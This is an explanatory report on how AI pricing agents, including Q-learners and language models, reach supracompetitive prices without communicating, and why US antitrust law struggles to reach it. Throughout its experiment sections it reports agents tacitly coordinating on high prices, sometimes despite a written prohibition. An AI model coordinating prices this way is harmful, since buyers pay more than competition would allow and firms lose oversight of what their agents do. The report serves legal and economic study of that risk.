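# Tacit coordination between AI agents and the laws that require agreement, intent or communication

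## What the law means by agreement, intent and communication, and how coordination arises without them

Tacit coordination occurs when several parties reach a joint outcome by observing and responding to each other's actions, without exchanging messages or promises. Economists call it tacit collusion when competing sellers reach a supracompetitive price this way, meaning a price above what independent competition would produce. US courts call it conscious parallelism and treat it as lawful by itself. Most laws against joint wrongdoing require something more. Price-fixing and criminal conspiracy laws require an agreement, while much of the law of market manipulation and securities fraud depends on intent.

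Long before AI, companies could coordinate in harmful ways without the agreement, intent or communication that the law requires. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp traces the worry back to at least 1941, when the economist Tibor Scitovsky argued that firms that learn from experience will end up behaving as though they had combined. But companies now give pricing and trading decisions to software that can monitor every rival all day and respond within seconds, and no one at the company has to know in advance what the software will do.

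### Two sellers and a price of 20

Suppose two firms sell the same product online. Each lets an AI agent (a program that chooses and carries out actions on its own) set its prices, and instructs it only to maximise long-run profit. Each agent sees the other firm's posted price, but the firms exchange no messages, and neither do the agents. Each unit costs either firm 10 to supply. Buyers purchase a total of 100 units a day at any price up to 20. They buy from the cheaper firm, or half from each if the prices are equal. No other firm can enter the market.

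Ordinary competition would push the price down to about 10, because at any higher price a firm gains by slightly undercutting its rival. At 10 neither firm earns anything, but neither can do better by changing its price alone. Each price is therefore a best response to the other, meaning the action that earns a party most given what the others are doing now. At 20 each firm earns 500 a day.

When both firms charge 20, either could earn more by posting 19.99, which would bring it all 100 units and 999 a day. Economists call this a deviation, meaning that one party departs from the joint outcome for an immediate gain. Punishment is the response that makes deviating unprofitable. If the rival drops its price to 10 after k days and both firms stay there for good, the deviator earns 999 a day for k days and nothing afterwards.

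Whether this is worth doing depends on how much the firm values later money. Let d be the daily discount factor, the value today of 1 earned tomorrow. A firm that sticks to 20 earns a stream worth 500/(1 − d). A firm that undercuts earns almost 1,000(1 − dᵏ)/(1 − d). The first is at least as large as the second when dᵏ is at least one half. With N firms, each gets 1,000/N a day by sticking to the high price, and the same steps give the general condition:

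dᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/N

This combines two results from *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission. The report derives one result for the number of firms and, separately, one for the time that passes before rivals can change their prices. Market size and the profit margin both cancel out.

As an example, we can set d at 0.95. That would imply a very impatient seller if only interest rates mattered, but it fits a seller who sees about a one in twenty chance each day that the market will vanish.

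| Number of firms | dᵏ must be at least | Slowest reaction that still holds the price at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 13 days |
| 3 | 0.67 | 7 days |
| 5 | 0.80 | 4 days |
| 10 | 0.90 | 2 days |
| 20 | 0.95 | 1 day |

Fast reaction helps sustain the high price because a firm that undercuts the others has less time to sell to everyone. Adding firms makes the price harder to sustain because each firm's share shrinks and its gain from undercutting grows. With ten firms, each earns only 100 a day by keeping to the high price and could earn nearly 1,000 by undercutting. Ivaldi and colleagues add that a larger group will probably find it harder to settle on the same price in the first place, though they concede that economists have written little on the point.

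Tacit coordination also depends on how accurately firms can observe each other's prices. Suppose each firm sees only its own sales, and on some days there are no buyers. A firm that sells nothing can't tell whether its rival undercut it or there was no demand. If it never punishes, the rival can cheat freely, so it must sometimes start a price war when the rival hasn't cheated. Ivaldi and colleagues work out this case for two firms that react in the next period. If the probability of no demand is m, coordination requires a discount factor of at least 1/(2(1 − m)), even when every price war lasts forever. The minimum is 0.625 if there are no buyers on one day in five. If there are none on half of all days, it rises to 1, and coordination is impossible because the discount factor is always below 1. Posted prices remove this problem because an agent can see its rival's price directly.

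If d reflected only an interest rate of 10% a year, the formula would imply that two firms could hold the price at 20 even if each took seven years to react, and that ten firms could do so with a lag of more than a year. Hardly anyone believes that real markets work like this. The condition shows only that the high price is stable once firms are charging it. The price of 10 is also stable, as are the prices in between. As Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge, theory does not predict which of these prices an industry will reach.

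The economists Ulrich Schwalbe, Kai-Uwe Kühn and Steve Tadelis have argued that three or more rivals are unlikely to settle on a common price unless they talk, whether people or programs set the prices. The competition lawyers Ezrachi and Stucke (2020) reply in *Sustainable and Unchallenged Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* that courts and enforcers on both sides of the Atlantic have repeatedly found durable tacit collusion in ordinary markets, with no sign of communication, and that merger control exists partly to prevent it. This evidence is limited because a court that finds no sign of communication can't easily tell firms that never spoke from firms that hid their calls well. But the economists' doubt is mostly about larger groups, and it is least persuasive for two sellers with identical costs and visible prices.

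### How a program gets to the high price

When people coordinate through prices alone, one seller usually leads. It raises its price for reasons unrelated to cost or demand, waits, and lowers it again if nobody follows. Software can also come to coordinate prices by trial and error.

One common method is Q-learning, in which a program learns the long-run value of each action in each situation. In the example, a situation could be yesterday's pair of prices and an action could be today's price. The program keeps a table with one number for every combination. Each day it picks the price with the highest number (now and then a random one, so that it keeps exploring), observes its profit and the new pair of prices, and revises the number it has just relied on:

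new value = (1 − a) × old value + a × (today's profit + d × best value in the new situation)

Here a, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly new experience replaces old. Since the situation includes the rival's last price, the table can come to favour a high price after the rival prices high and a low price after the rival cuts, a scheme of reward and punishment that no programmer wrote. This scheme depends on memory of past prices. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2018) uses a simple two-price game to show that if firms' prices ignore history, the low price is the only stable outcome, however long they compete.

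Language-model agents work differently. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) describes such an agent as a large language model plus surrounding software that runs a loop of planning a step, acting through the available tools and observing the outcome. The owner gives instructions in ordinary sentences. The agent has no table to fill in, and it need not begin with random prices because the model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text, presumably including a good deal about pricing and price wars.

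Harrington describes a case very close to the two-firm example. Two managers adopt learning programs. Neither knows that the other has done so, and neither can understand the software. Profits dip at first, then prices and profits rise and level off. Each manager is pleased with the result and keeps the program. In 2018 Harrington largely had to assume that this could happen. Experiments have since produced it in simulated markets, first with Q-learning and then with language models. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that language models reached supracompetitive prices quickly and without instructions to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls this autonomous algorithmic collusion, where "autonomous" means that no human designed the programs to collude.

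### Three things that are easy to confuse

Agreement, intent and communication are different kinds of thing, but lawyers often discuss them together because an ordinary cartel involves all three and the same email proves them.

An agreement is a commitment to a common scheme shared by two or more parties. A court may find it proved directly or infer it from circumstances. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and Hovenkamp notes that each of those three words requires an agreement between independent actors.

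Intent is a state of mind that one person can have alone. Criminal lawyers call the mental state that an offence requires mens rea. The corresponding term in securities law is scienter, which means intent to deceive or manipulate and in many courts includes recklessness. In US prosecutions for price fixing, lower courts have required the government to prove that the defendant knowingly joined the agreement (Ezrachi and Stucke, 2017, *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion*). The government need not prove that the defendant wanted to harm competition, and a good motive is no defence. So the claim that "there was no intent" would help a defendant in such a case only if it means that nobody meant to join an agreement, not if it means that nobody meant any harm.

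Communication is an event in which one party sends a message and another receives it. It is usually the evidence for agreement and intent. Harrington explains why courts came to rely on it so heavily. Pricing is collusive because of the strategy behind it, a plan to reward rivals for high prices and punish them for low ones, and with human managers that plan exists only in their heads. An outsider sees only the prices, which could have an innocent cause. A message between rivals is the closest an outsider can get to seeing what they were thinking.

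Agreement, intent and communication do not always occur together, even in ordinary situations. Rivals can discuss prices without agreeing on anything. If several landlords each promise the same software company to charge whatever rent it recommends, each has made an agreement with that company, though the landlords may never have spoken to one another. A single seller can intend to end discounting in its market and try to do so on its own.

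The two-firm example lacks communication, at least if the word means a message. Sethi's *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* treats prices as a language in which rivals can propose and accept terms, and an agent that raises its price from 12 to 20 and waits looks rather like it is making an offer. But sellers have to show their prices to customers. If a posted price counted as communication between rivals, any shop's displayed prices would be evidence of a cartel, and the term would no longer help courts tell one case from another.

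Intent is missing on the first day. The managers asked for profit, which every firm wants, and neither foresaw a price of 20. Reid and colleagues caution that words such as "colluding", when applied to software, describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects and do not imply an intention. Intent is less clear a year later, because by then the managers can see that the price has settled at twice the cost and they have kept using the software. Whether knowing the result amounts to a guilty state of mind will depend on the offence.

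Of the three elements, agreement is the contested one. Harrington concludes that there was none, because the managers adopted the programs independently and there was no meeting of minds. Sethi concludes that there was one, but defines an unlawful agreement as coordination by means that have no significant efficiency justification and that courts can practicably forbid. Under that definition, using a pricing program that rewards and punishes rivals can be enough. The two seem to disagree about whether "agreement" should describe something that passed between people or mark the coordination that courts ought to stop, rather than about any fact in the example. On the first reading, which is the usual one, the example lacks agreement, intent and communication.

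Buyers are harmed as much as if two executives had agreed to fix the price, paying 1,000 a day more than they would under competition. Each firm's pricing rule also gives the other a reason to keep its price high, which Harrington regards as the essence of collusion in the economic sense. The problem is partly one of vocabulary. Ivaldi and colleagues observed in 2003 that "tacit collusion" need not involve collusion in the legal sense, and that "tacit coordination" would be a better term for lawyers.

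### Four ways to arrive at 20

The same price can come about in several ways, and whether it is legal depends almost entirely on how it came about. Ezrachi and Stucke divided these ways into four scenarios, which most later writers on the subject have adopted. In the two-firm market, the scenarios are as follows.

- Messenger. The two managers agree on 20 and use software to post the price and catch cheating. The program only carries out a human cartel. Evidence of agreement is strong, and the conduct is illegal per se, meaning that a court does not ask whether the price was reasonable.
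- Hub and Spoke. Both firms take their prices from the same supplier's program, and it gives both of them 20. Each firm (a spoke) plainly has an agreement with the supplier (the hub). What is uncertain is the rim, an agreement between the competitors themselves. Evidence of intent helps to show what the arrangement was for, and a court may either condemn it per se or weigh its harms against its benefits.
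- Predictable Agent. Each firm, on its own, programs its software to follow price rises and punish cuts, aware that the other is probably doing the same. There is no agreement. There may be evidence of motive and awareness, which could matter under laws that do not require an agreement.
- Digital Eye. Each firm sets only a goal, such as profit, and a self-learning program discovers for itself that coordination serves it. Ezrachi and Stucke find evidence of neither agreement nor intent here, and describe liability as unclear.

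The example belongs under Digital Eye. Instructing the program to obey the law would not solve the problem. In Ezrachi and Stucke's version, the program already operates under rules that prohibit price fixing and market sharing, but these rules don't prevent tacit collusion because it is not price fixing in the legal sense.

The scenarios are harder to separate than the list suggests, particularly for language-model agents. A firm that writes "follow increases and punish discounts" into its instructions fits Predictable Agent. A firm that merely tells its agent to be careful about starting price wars is harder to classify. Fish and colleagues found that seemingly innocuous phrases in the instructions substantially change how far prices rise above the competitive level, so a manager could push the price towards 20 without noticing. If both agents run on the same company's model, that company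 looks a little like a hub, although it recommends no prices and may not know that either firm exists.

A fifth scenario, from Schwartz (2026), *Anticompetitive Interdependence in “Gullible” Pricing Algorithms*, requires no learning. Many online sellers use simple rules that copy a competitor's price. Suppose one of the two firms does this and its program updates every minute. The other firm can then gain almost nothing by undercutting, since its advantage lasts a minute, and it can bring both prices up to 20 by raising its own. Schwartz calls the copying program a Gullible Agent and considers it the more pressing danger, partly because pricing software did not yet seem capable of playing the Digital Eye role. The experiments with language models weaken that reason, at least for simulated markets, but a program can still help keep prices high without representing profit or a rival's strategy.

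Simple pricing rules can also produce an absurdly high price without collusion. Sethi describes two Amazon sellers who priced the same biology book by formula in 2011. One charged 1.27059 times the other's last price, and the other charged 0.99830 times the first's. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27%, and the book's price eventually passed $23 million. Each program responded to the other, and the price was far above any competitive level, but neither rule rewarded or punished anything, and neither seller could have expected to find a buyer.

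## What pricing agents have done without communicating

In simulated markets, pricing programs have repeatedly reached prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages. Evidence from real markets is much more limited. One careful study of German petrol stations had to infer from price data which stations were using pricing software.

### Q-learning and German petrol stations

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment on which most later work builds. Two Q-learning programs sold competing products in a simulated market. Each saw the prices both had charged in the previous period, and they had no other contact. The programs consistently learned to charge prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a limited time, and then both gradually raised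 their prices again. The result held when the firms differed in cost or demand, when the number of firms changed, and under several kinds of uncertainty.

In this market the products are not identical, so a firm that undercuts its rival wins some of the rival's customers rather than all of them. Most of the later experiments reuse it with the same numbers. Firm i's sales are

qᵢ = exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (1 + Σ exp((2 − pⱼ)/0.25))

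where the sum runs over all the firms, the 1 represents the option of buying nothing, and each unit costs 1 to supply. Competition leaves a margin here because some buyers prefer one product to another. If N firms charge the same price p and each sells q, the competitive price satisfies p − 1 = 0.25/(1 − q). The price that a single owner of all the firms would choose satisfies p − 1 = 0.25/(1 − Nq). With two firms these come to 1.47 and 1.92.

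Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how pricing software affected the margins of petrol stations in Germany, where it became widely available in 2017. They did not know when any station had adopted the software, so they searched each station's data for an abrupt change in the signs of automated pricing. Most of the changes fell around the time the software spread. Because stations might adopt software when their margins are about to change for other reasons, the researchers used adoption by a station's headquarters as an instrument, meaning something that makes the station more likely to adopt but should not otherwise affect its local margin.

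Margins rose after stations adopted the pricing software, but not at stations without a local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it. If the software had merely predicted demand better, stations without a local competitor should have gained too, so the pattern suggests weaker competition.

The study can't show how competition weakened. Harrington (2024) notes that many German petrol retailers adopted a program from one company, a2i Systems. Rival stations may therefore have shared a supplier, which would put some of these markets closer to Hub and Spoke than to Digital Eye. Alternatively, the software may have reacted to rivals faster without learning anything.

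### Language models with a short instruction

Fish and colleagues put GPT-4 into the two-firm market in place of the Q-learners. Each agent saw both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profit, and notes it had written to itself the period before. It did not know the demand formula, or that its rival was a computer. They ran the market 42 times for 300 periods each, half with a prompt that repeated the instruction not to undermine profitability and half with a prompt that added that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices rose above the competitive level with both prompts, but with the first the firms earned close to monopoly profits, and some charged more than a monopolist would.

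The agents sometimes wrote in their notes that they wanted to avoid price wars. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early periods of finished runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes and let it choose again. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly margin, and fell by about as much when the sentence was about undercutting instead. These effects are small but are better evidence than the notes alone, because a model's stated reasons may not be what drives its choice.

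In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the first treatment with the newer GPT-5.2, set to reason at length before answering. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72. Profits ended a little under halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. GPT-5.2 still kept prices above the competitive level, but its profits were lower than GPT-4's.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) also found high prices in a market like the one with the price of 20, where the cheaper seller takes every buyer. Two language-model agents could hold prices well above cost if each posted a new price every period after reading the full price history. Agents that saw only summaries of past results, and set probabilities over prices every 25 periods, drifted towards the competitive price instead. A firm might choose the second arrangement just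 to save money on calls to the model. Someone who inspected only the model and its instructions could miss the difference between the two arrangements.

### Adding firms

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) investigated what stops agents from coordinating. They ran a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in the same kind of market, ten times per condition, for up to 1,000 periods each time. Agents normally saw every firm's past prices and their own sales and profits. A run counted as converged once all prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods.

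Two agents instructed to value future profit settled at 1.80, 22% above the competitive price. Keppo and colleagues report rises of 36% with three firms, 11% with four and 3% with five, and conclude that coordination fails at five. But they measured all the rises against 1.47, the competitive price for two firms, and the competitive price falls as firms are added. Solving the two pricing conditions above for each number of firms gives different results.

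| Firms | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price reached | Rise reported | Rise over the competitive price for that many firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Three agents reached the monopoly price of 2.00, although that is also a round number and so easy to settle on. Four agents raised the price by about as much as two did. The five-firm runs never converged, yet the lowest price in the market at the end still averaged 15% above the competitive level. But four firms took 542 periods to converge, against 195 for two, and with four or five firms prices ended much further below the monopoly level. These results suggest that extra rivals made coordination harder, which is a weaker conclusion than the one Keppo and colleagues draw.

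### Mixing models

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, kept the number of firms at four and varied which models ran them. The models were the cheapest from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning turned down as far as each would allow. Every agent saw all four prices for the last 20 periods, along with its own sales and profit. Lee tried 11 combinations, with 20 runs of 200 periods for each, and scored them with a profit index:

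index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits. The competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05.

| Who ran the four firms | Average price | Profit index | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
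| GPT only | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 1 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

GPT's score is negative because its firms' prices mostly drifted so far above the monopoly level that buyers left the market, not because the firms competed.

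The opening price strongly affected where prices settled. Every Gemini firm opened at 3.00 and every Claude firm at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which these two models almost stopped changing them. Markets with two Gemini firms started higher and usually settled higher. The firms that kept prices up gained less from doing so than their rivals did. In the Gemini and DeepSeek market, the Gemini firms charged 1.85 on average, while the DeepSeek firms charged 1.79, sold more and earned more.

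### Why the two studies disagree about mixed markets

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between agents tend to break coordination. The price increase shrank from 22% to 10% when they paired a patient agent with one that cared only about the current period, and to 7% when one agent could not see the other's past prices. A language model paired with a Q-learner never converged, and prices ended 2% above the competitive level if the Q-learner had stopped learning and 8% above if it was still learning. Lee, by contrast, finds no significant difference overall between mixed markets, where the index averaged 0.31, and uniform ones, where it averaged 0.40.

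Most of the conflict between the two studies comes from differences in the agents they mixed. Keppo and colleagues varied the agents' goals, information and type of program, while Lee's agents were all language models with the same goal and information. When Keppo and colleagues varied only the model, pairing the 32-billion-parameter version with a 14-billion-parameter one, prices rose by 21%, almost the same as with two identical agents. This fits Lee's result well.

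Lee's GPT agents, in the second study, roughly resembled the Q-learner in the first. They kept making small moves towards their rivals' prices and never settled, and two of them were enough to keep prices moving in almost any market. But prices can be high without settling, as they were in the Gemini and GPT market, so a failure to converge is weak evidence of competition in either study.

The Q-learner's training is another reason for caution. It had learned its prices against another Q-learner before it competed against a language model, and 1,000 periods is very little time for such a program to learn something new. The two programs didn't coordinate when first paired, which may be the realistic case, but the experiment doesn't rule out that they could learn to.

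Lee's market with one model from each vendor gives the best support for the idea that variety protects buyers. Its average price was only about 6% above the competitive level, and half the runs ended near that level. The statistical evidence is fairly weak, because none of the individual effects is significant in the main test after correcting for the seven mixtures Lee tested, though the one-of-each market passes a second test. One of the four models was also GPT, which behaved erratically, so it's hard to separate its effect from that of variety. Overall, which agents are in the market seems to matter more than how many kinds there are.

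The size of the effect also varies between models. Keppo and colleagues repeated part of their study with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using five runs per condition. Two patient agents priced 57% above the competitive level. Prices were still 36% above that level when the agents were unequally patient and 42% above it when they had unequal data, so the high prices do not seem fragile with this model.

### How likely this is outside the laboratory

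Sceptics have long objected that Q-learning takes too long to train. Keppo and colleagues, following Calvano and colleagues, waited until a program's preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 periods in a row. That is about 274 years at one price a day. At one price a minute it is about ten weeks, but few firms would let a program experiment on their customers for that long. Training in a simulator first would avoid this problem, though the Q-learner's trouble with an unfamiliar rival suggests that what it learns may not carry over. The objection applies much less to language models, which need no separate training for pricing. In most of Lee's combinations, the runs that settled did so within about 30 periods.

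A second doubt is that the experiments mostly use identical agents. The results on mixed models partly answer this. Fish and colleagues also paired agents with different instructions and still found prices above the competitive level, with the lower-priced agent earning more. The evidence on differing goals is less clear. Keppo and colleagues told agents to ignore the future entirely, and those agents priced at 1.47, exactly the competitive level. Fish and colleagues told theirs only that earlier profit is better than later profit, and the average price barely moved, from 1.689 to 1.685. With this instruction, the agents mentioned price wars more often in their notes, perhaps because it drew attention to the future. Probably few firms would tell a pricing agent to ignore the future entirely, so the result from Fish and colleagues seems the better guide to practice.

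A stronger objection is that none of these language-model experiments had more than five sellers, while a popular product on an online marketplace can have far more. The worry is most serious for concentrated markets, such as a small town with two or three petrol stations.

The simulations are also simpler than real markets, where demand shifts, products differ in quality and new sellers arrive. Fish and colleagues found that the effect survived random changes in demand and unequal product quality, but no new sellers entered their market and costs never changed. Simulations could also understate the problem, because they mostly use models without tuning them. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that ordinary agents kept prices high only unsteadily. When a procedure repeatedly revised their instructions, the agents kept prices high more steadily,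 including in markets they had not seen before. A firm that tunes its agent for profit might get a similar result without seeking it.

Firms could also instruct their agents not to collude. In the GPT-5-mini runs, Keppo and colleagues found that this instruction lowered the price for two patient agents to 1.04, barely above cost. But Lee cites another 2026 experiment, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which two firms chose quantities rather than prices and a written prohibition did not reduce collusion. So such an instruction may work for some models and markets, but relying on it would be risky.

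Fish and colleagues mention Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, among the businesses that have adopted generative AI for pricing. They also cite research showing that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This only suggests coordination, because software can also raise markups by charging each customer closer to the most they would pay. As of January 2026, Keppo and colleagues thought language-model pricing was too recent to have produced large-scale public data.

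This evidence suggests that language-model agents could realistically coordinate tacitly where a few sellers can see each other's prices, but it is too early to say that this is already common. The German study is still the best evidence that pricing software can weaken competition outside a simulator, though it covers an earlier generation of software.

### Whether anyone would punish a price cut

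Agents may charge high prices even if they would not punish a rival for undercutting them. In Lee's markets, once prices had settled, a Gemini firm cut its own price in the period after a new undercut only 22% of the time, and a Claude firm only 18%. If three firms charge 2.05 and the fourth drops to 1.50, the fourth firm's profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 a period. With rivals this passive, undercutting would often be profitable, so prices may stay high simply because firms don't try it.

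In four of the Gemini-only runs, all four firms stayed at their opening price of 3.00, where each earned less than half the competitive profit. The firms described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. By the demand formula, a firm that cut its price to 1.90 on its own would have earned about fifteen times as much that period, yet no threat was needed to keep prices at 3.00.

An agent's price can follow its rival's without any rewards or punishments. Tran and Yu (2026) point out in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that a firm that cares only about today's profit will also lower its price somewhat when a rival does. Fish and colleagues' finding that an agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price is therefore consistent with rewards and punishments but does not establish them. When Tran and Yu forced price cuts in copies of running markets, Q-learners punished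 the cuts, but only one of nine untrained language-model agents did. Many of the high prices in these experiments may therefore not be collusive in Harrington's sense, which requires rewards and punishments.

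## Deciding whether there is an agreement under the US Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade. Because every contract restrains trade a little, the Supreme Court has limited the ban to unreasonable restraints. A court therefore asks whether two or more independent parties made an agreement, and then whether it restrained trade unreasonably.

Courts usually judge whether an agreement is reasonable by studying the market and weighing the harm to competition against any benefits, a method called the rule of reason. They skip this analysis for price fixing between competitors, which is illegal per se. If the two sellers in the example had agreed to charge 20, they couldn't defend themselves by arguing that the price was fair or that buyers gained in some other way. Their liability therefore depends almost entirely on whether they made an agreement.

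### What counts as an agreement

Courts usually define an agreement in broad terms. The Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), an appeal about hotel-pricing software, gives four formulas: a "unity of purpose", a "common design and understanding", a "meeting of minds" and a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". An agreement can be unwritten and even unspoken. Plaintiffs may prove one entirely with circumstantial evidence, since price fixers seldom leave a record that outsiders can find. But each formula describes something the parties share, so two firms that separately decide to charge 20 do not have a common plan just because their prices match.

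In the 1930s a Texas cinema business wrote to eight film distributors, asking each to impose the same restrictions on the cheaper cinemas that showed its films later. The letter named all eight as addressees, so each distributor knew that the others had received the same request. The distributors accepted much of the request in separate agreements. In *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. United States* (1939), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this evidence supported an inference that the distributors had acted together. Competitors can conspire by accepting an invitation to join a plan if they know that the plan calls for joint action and will necessarily restrain trade. The Court also counted it against the distributors that they offered weak evidence when they had stronger evidence available.

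The Court went a little further in a 1946 case against the large cigarette makers, saying that no formal agreement is necessary. *The Seminal Conspiracy Cases* notes that the evidence was purely circumstantial, with no testimony or document showing that the companies had agreed.

In *Theatre Enterprises, Inc. v. Paramount Film Distributing Corp* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a jury may infer an agreement from parallel behaviour, but that such behaviour does not prove one conclusively and is not an offence in itself. A suburban cinema six miles from the centre of Baltimore had asked several film distributors, one by one, for newly released films. All of them refused, for much the same reasons. For example, the cinema drew on an area less than a tenth the size of a downtown cinema's, and no downtown cinema would give up its priority. A jury found for the distributors, and the cinema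 argued that the judge should have decided the matter in its favour without the jury. The Court rejected that argument. The crucial question was whether the refusals came from "independent decision or from an agreement, tacit or express", and the parallel refusals did not settle it, even though the same distributors had conspired over similar restrictions elsewhere in the country.

A tacit agreement is a shared commitment that nobody has put into words, while tacit coordination requires only that each party responds to what the other does. To find an agreement, US courts have generally required more than firms responding to each other's prices, though some scholars argue that coordination by algorithm amounts to a tacit agreement.

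Justice Kennedy wrote in Brooke Group (1993) that conscious parallelism, in which firms in a concentrated market recognise that they depend on each other and set their prices accordingly, is "not in itself unlawful". The case was about whether a cigarette maker had sold below cost to slow the growth of cheap generic brands. Kennedy also thought this kind of coordination was hard to do well, because firms have only uncertain and ambiguous signals to go on. That was a reasonable description of cigarette executives in the 1980s, but it fits less well when each firm's agent can read the other's exact price every minute.

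In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly*, Justice Souter (2007) applied the same distinction to the complaint that starts a lawsuit. Telephone subscribers had sued the regional companies that succeeded AT&T's local monopoly, alleging that the companies had all obstructed new competitors and stayed out of each other's territories. They also quoted a chief executive who had said that competing in another company's territory might be a good way to make a quick dollar but wasn't right. The Court held that the complaint should be dismissed. A plaintiff must allege enough facts to suggest that the defendants made an agreement, and parallel conduct that could just as well be independent doesn't meet this standard.

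Souter's main practical concern was the cost of discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and answer questions. A complaint must give reason to expect that discovery will turn up evidence of a conspiracy, but it need not show that a conspiracy is probable. Both sides in *Twombly* agreed, for example, that a complaint would suffice if it alleged that several competitors had made complex and unprecedented changes in pricing structure at the same moment, for no discernible reason other than conspiracy.

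This rule creates a particular difficulty when software sets the prices. The best evidence of what an agent did is in its code, instructions and logs, which a plaintiff normally sees only after winning the right to discovery. Until then, the plaintiff must rely on prices, marketing material and the firms' public statements.

A plaintiff who obtains discovery can still lose before trial if the defendants ask for summary judgment, which a judge grants if the evidence could not support a verdict against them. To avoid this, the plaintiff needs evidence that tends to rule out independent action. According to Justia's summary of *Aircraft Check Servs. Co. v. Verizon Wireless* (2015), customers accused mobile phone companies of conspiring to raise the price of text messages. The companies won summary judgment after three years of discovery, and the Seventh Circuit affirmed it because the evidence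 fitted independent parallel behaviour as well as it fitted conspiracy. Judge Posner, who wrote the opinion, concluded that collusion "is illegal only when based on agreement" (quoted by FindLaw).

The amount of harm does not change this. In an earlier case, cigarette wholesalers alleged overcharges of nearly $12 billion. According to the Eleventh Circuit, the district court ruled for the manufacturers because it saw only conscious parallelism.

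### Parallel conduct and the plus factors

A plaintiff with no direct evidence of an agreement must show parallel conduct and plus factors, which are additional facts from which a court may infer an agreement. The Third Circuit recognises three plus factors and says there may be others.

- Motive. The defendant had a reason to join a price-fixing conspiracy. High debts, few competitors and barriers that keep new firms out can all help to show this.
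- Action against self-interest. The defendant did something that would be irrational for a firm in a competitive market.
- Evidence of a traditional conspiracy. The defendants exchanged assurances or otherwise adopted a common plan. A court can infer this even if nobody can point to a meeting, a conversation or a document.

Motive and action against self-interest are weak evidence of agreement when there are only a few sellers. In the two-firm example, both firms have a motive because both earn more at 20 than at 10. Charging 20 would be irrational in a competitive market, because the firm would lose every customer. But with only two sellers it can be rational, because undercutting is unprofitable if the rival responds quickly. In that case, a selfish firm would keep its price up even if it had never spoken to its rival.

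So both factors are present whenever tacit coordination is profitable, whether or not anyone made an agreement. The Third Circuit has said in earlier cases that, in such markets, these factors largely show only that the firms are interdependent.

Some acts against self-interest are stronger evidence of an agreement than others. A firm that gives a competitor confidential information about its current prices normally makes itself easier to undercut, so it has little reason to do so unless it expects something in return. The Third Circuit cites its own earlier remark that interdependence may not explain such disclosures, and an article by Kovacic and others that calls the passing of information between competitors a "super plus factor". Exchanging information is not illegal per se and can have innocent uses. But having few sellers in a market doesn't automatically lead them to exchange information,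 which is why such exchanges became so important in the cases about pricing software.

### Two rulings on the same hotel software

Cendyn sells software that recommends room prices to hotels. Guests sued Cendyn and casino-hotels in Las Vegas, and other guests brought a similar case about Atlantic City. District courts dismissed both complaints. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit upheld the Las Vegas dismissal in August 2025, and the Third Circuit reversed the Atlantic City dismissal on 29 July 2026.

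The Las Vegas guests made a hub-and-spoke claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use Cendyn's software and follow its prices. The district court found no facts to suggest such an agreement, and the guests abandoned this claim on appeal. They pursued only their other claim, that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn, taken together, had raised room prices on the Las Vegas Strip.

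In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, Bea (2025), writing for the Ninth Circuit, accepted that each licence was an agreement but held that none restrained trade in hotel rooms. Each licence required the hotel to pay and Cendyn to supply the software. The hotel remained free to reject the recommended price and to use other software, and it had as much incentive as before to compete for guests. The later rise in prices did not matter, because a firm can raise its price independently and a plaintiff must show that the agreement itself harmed competition.

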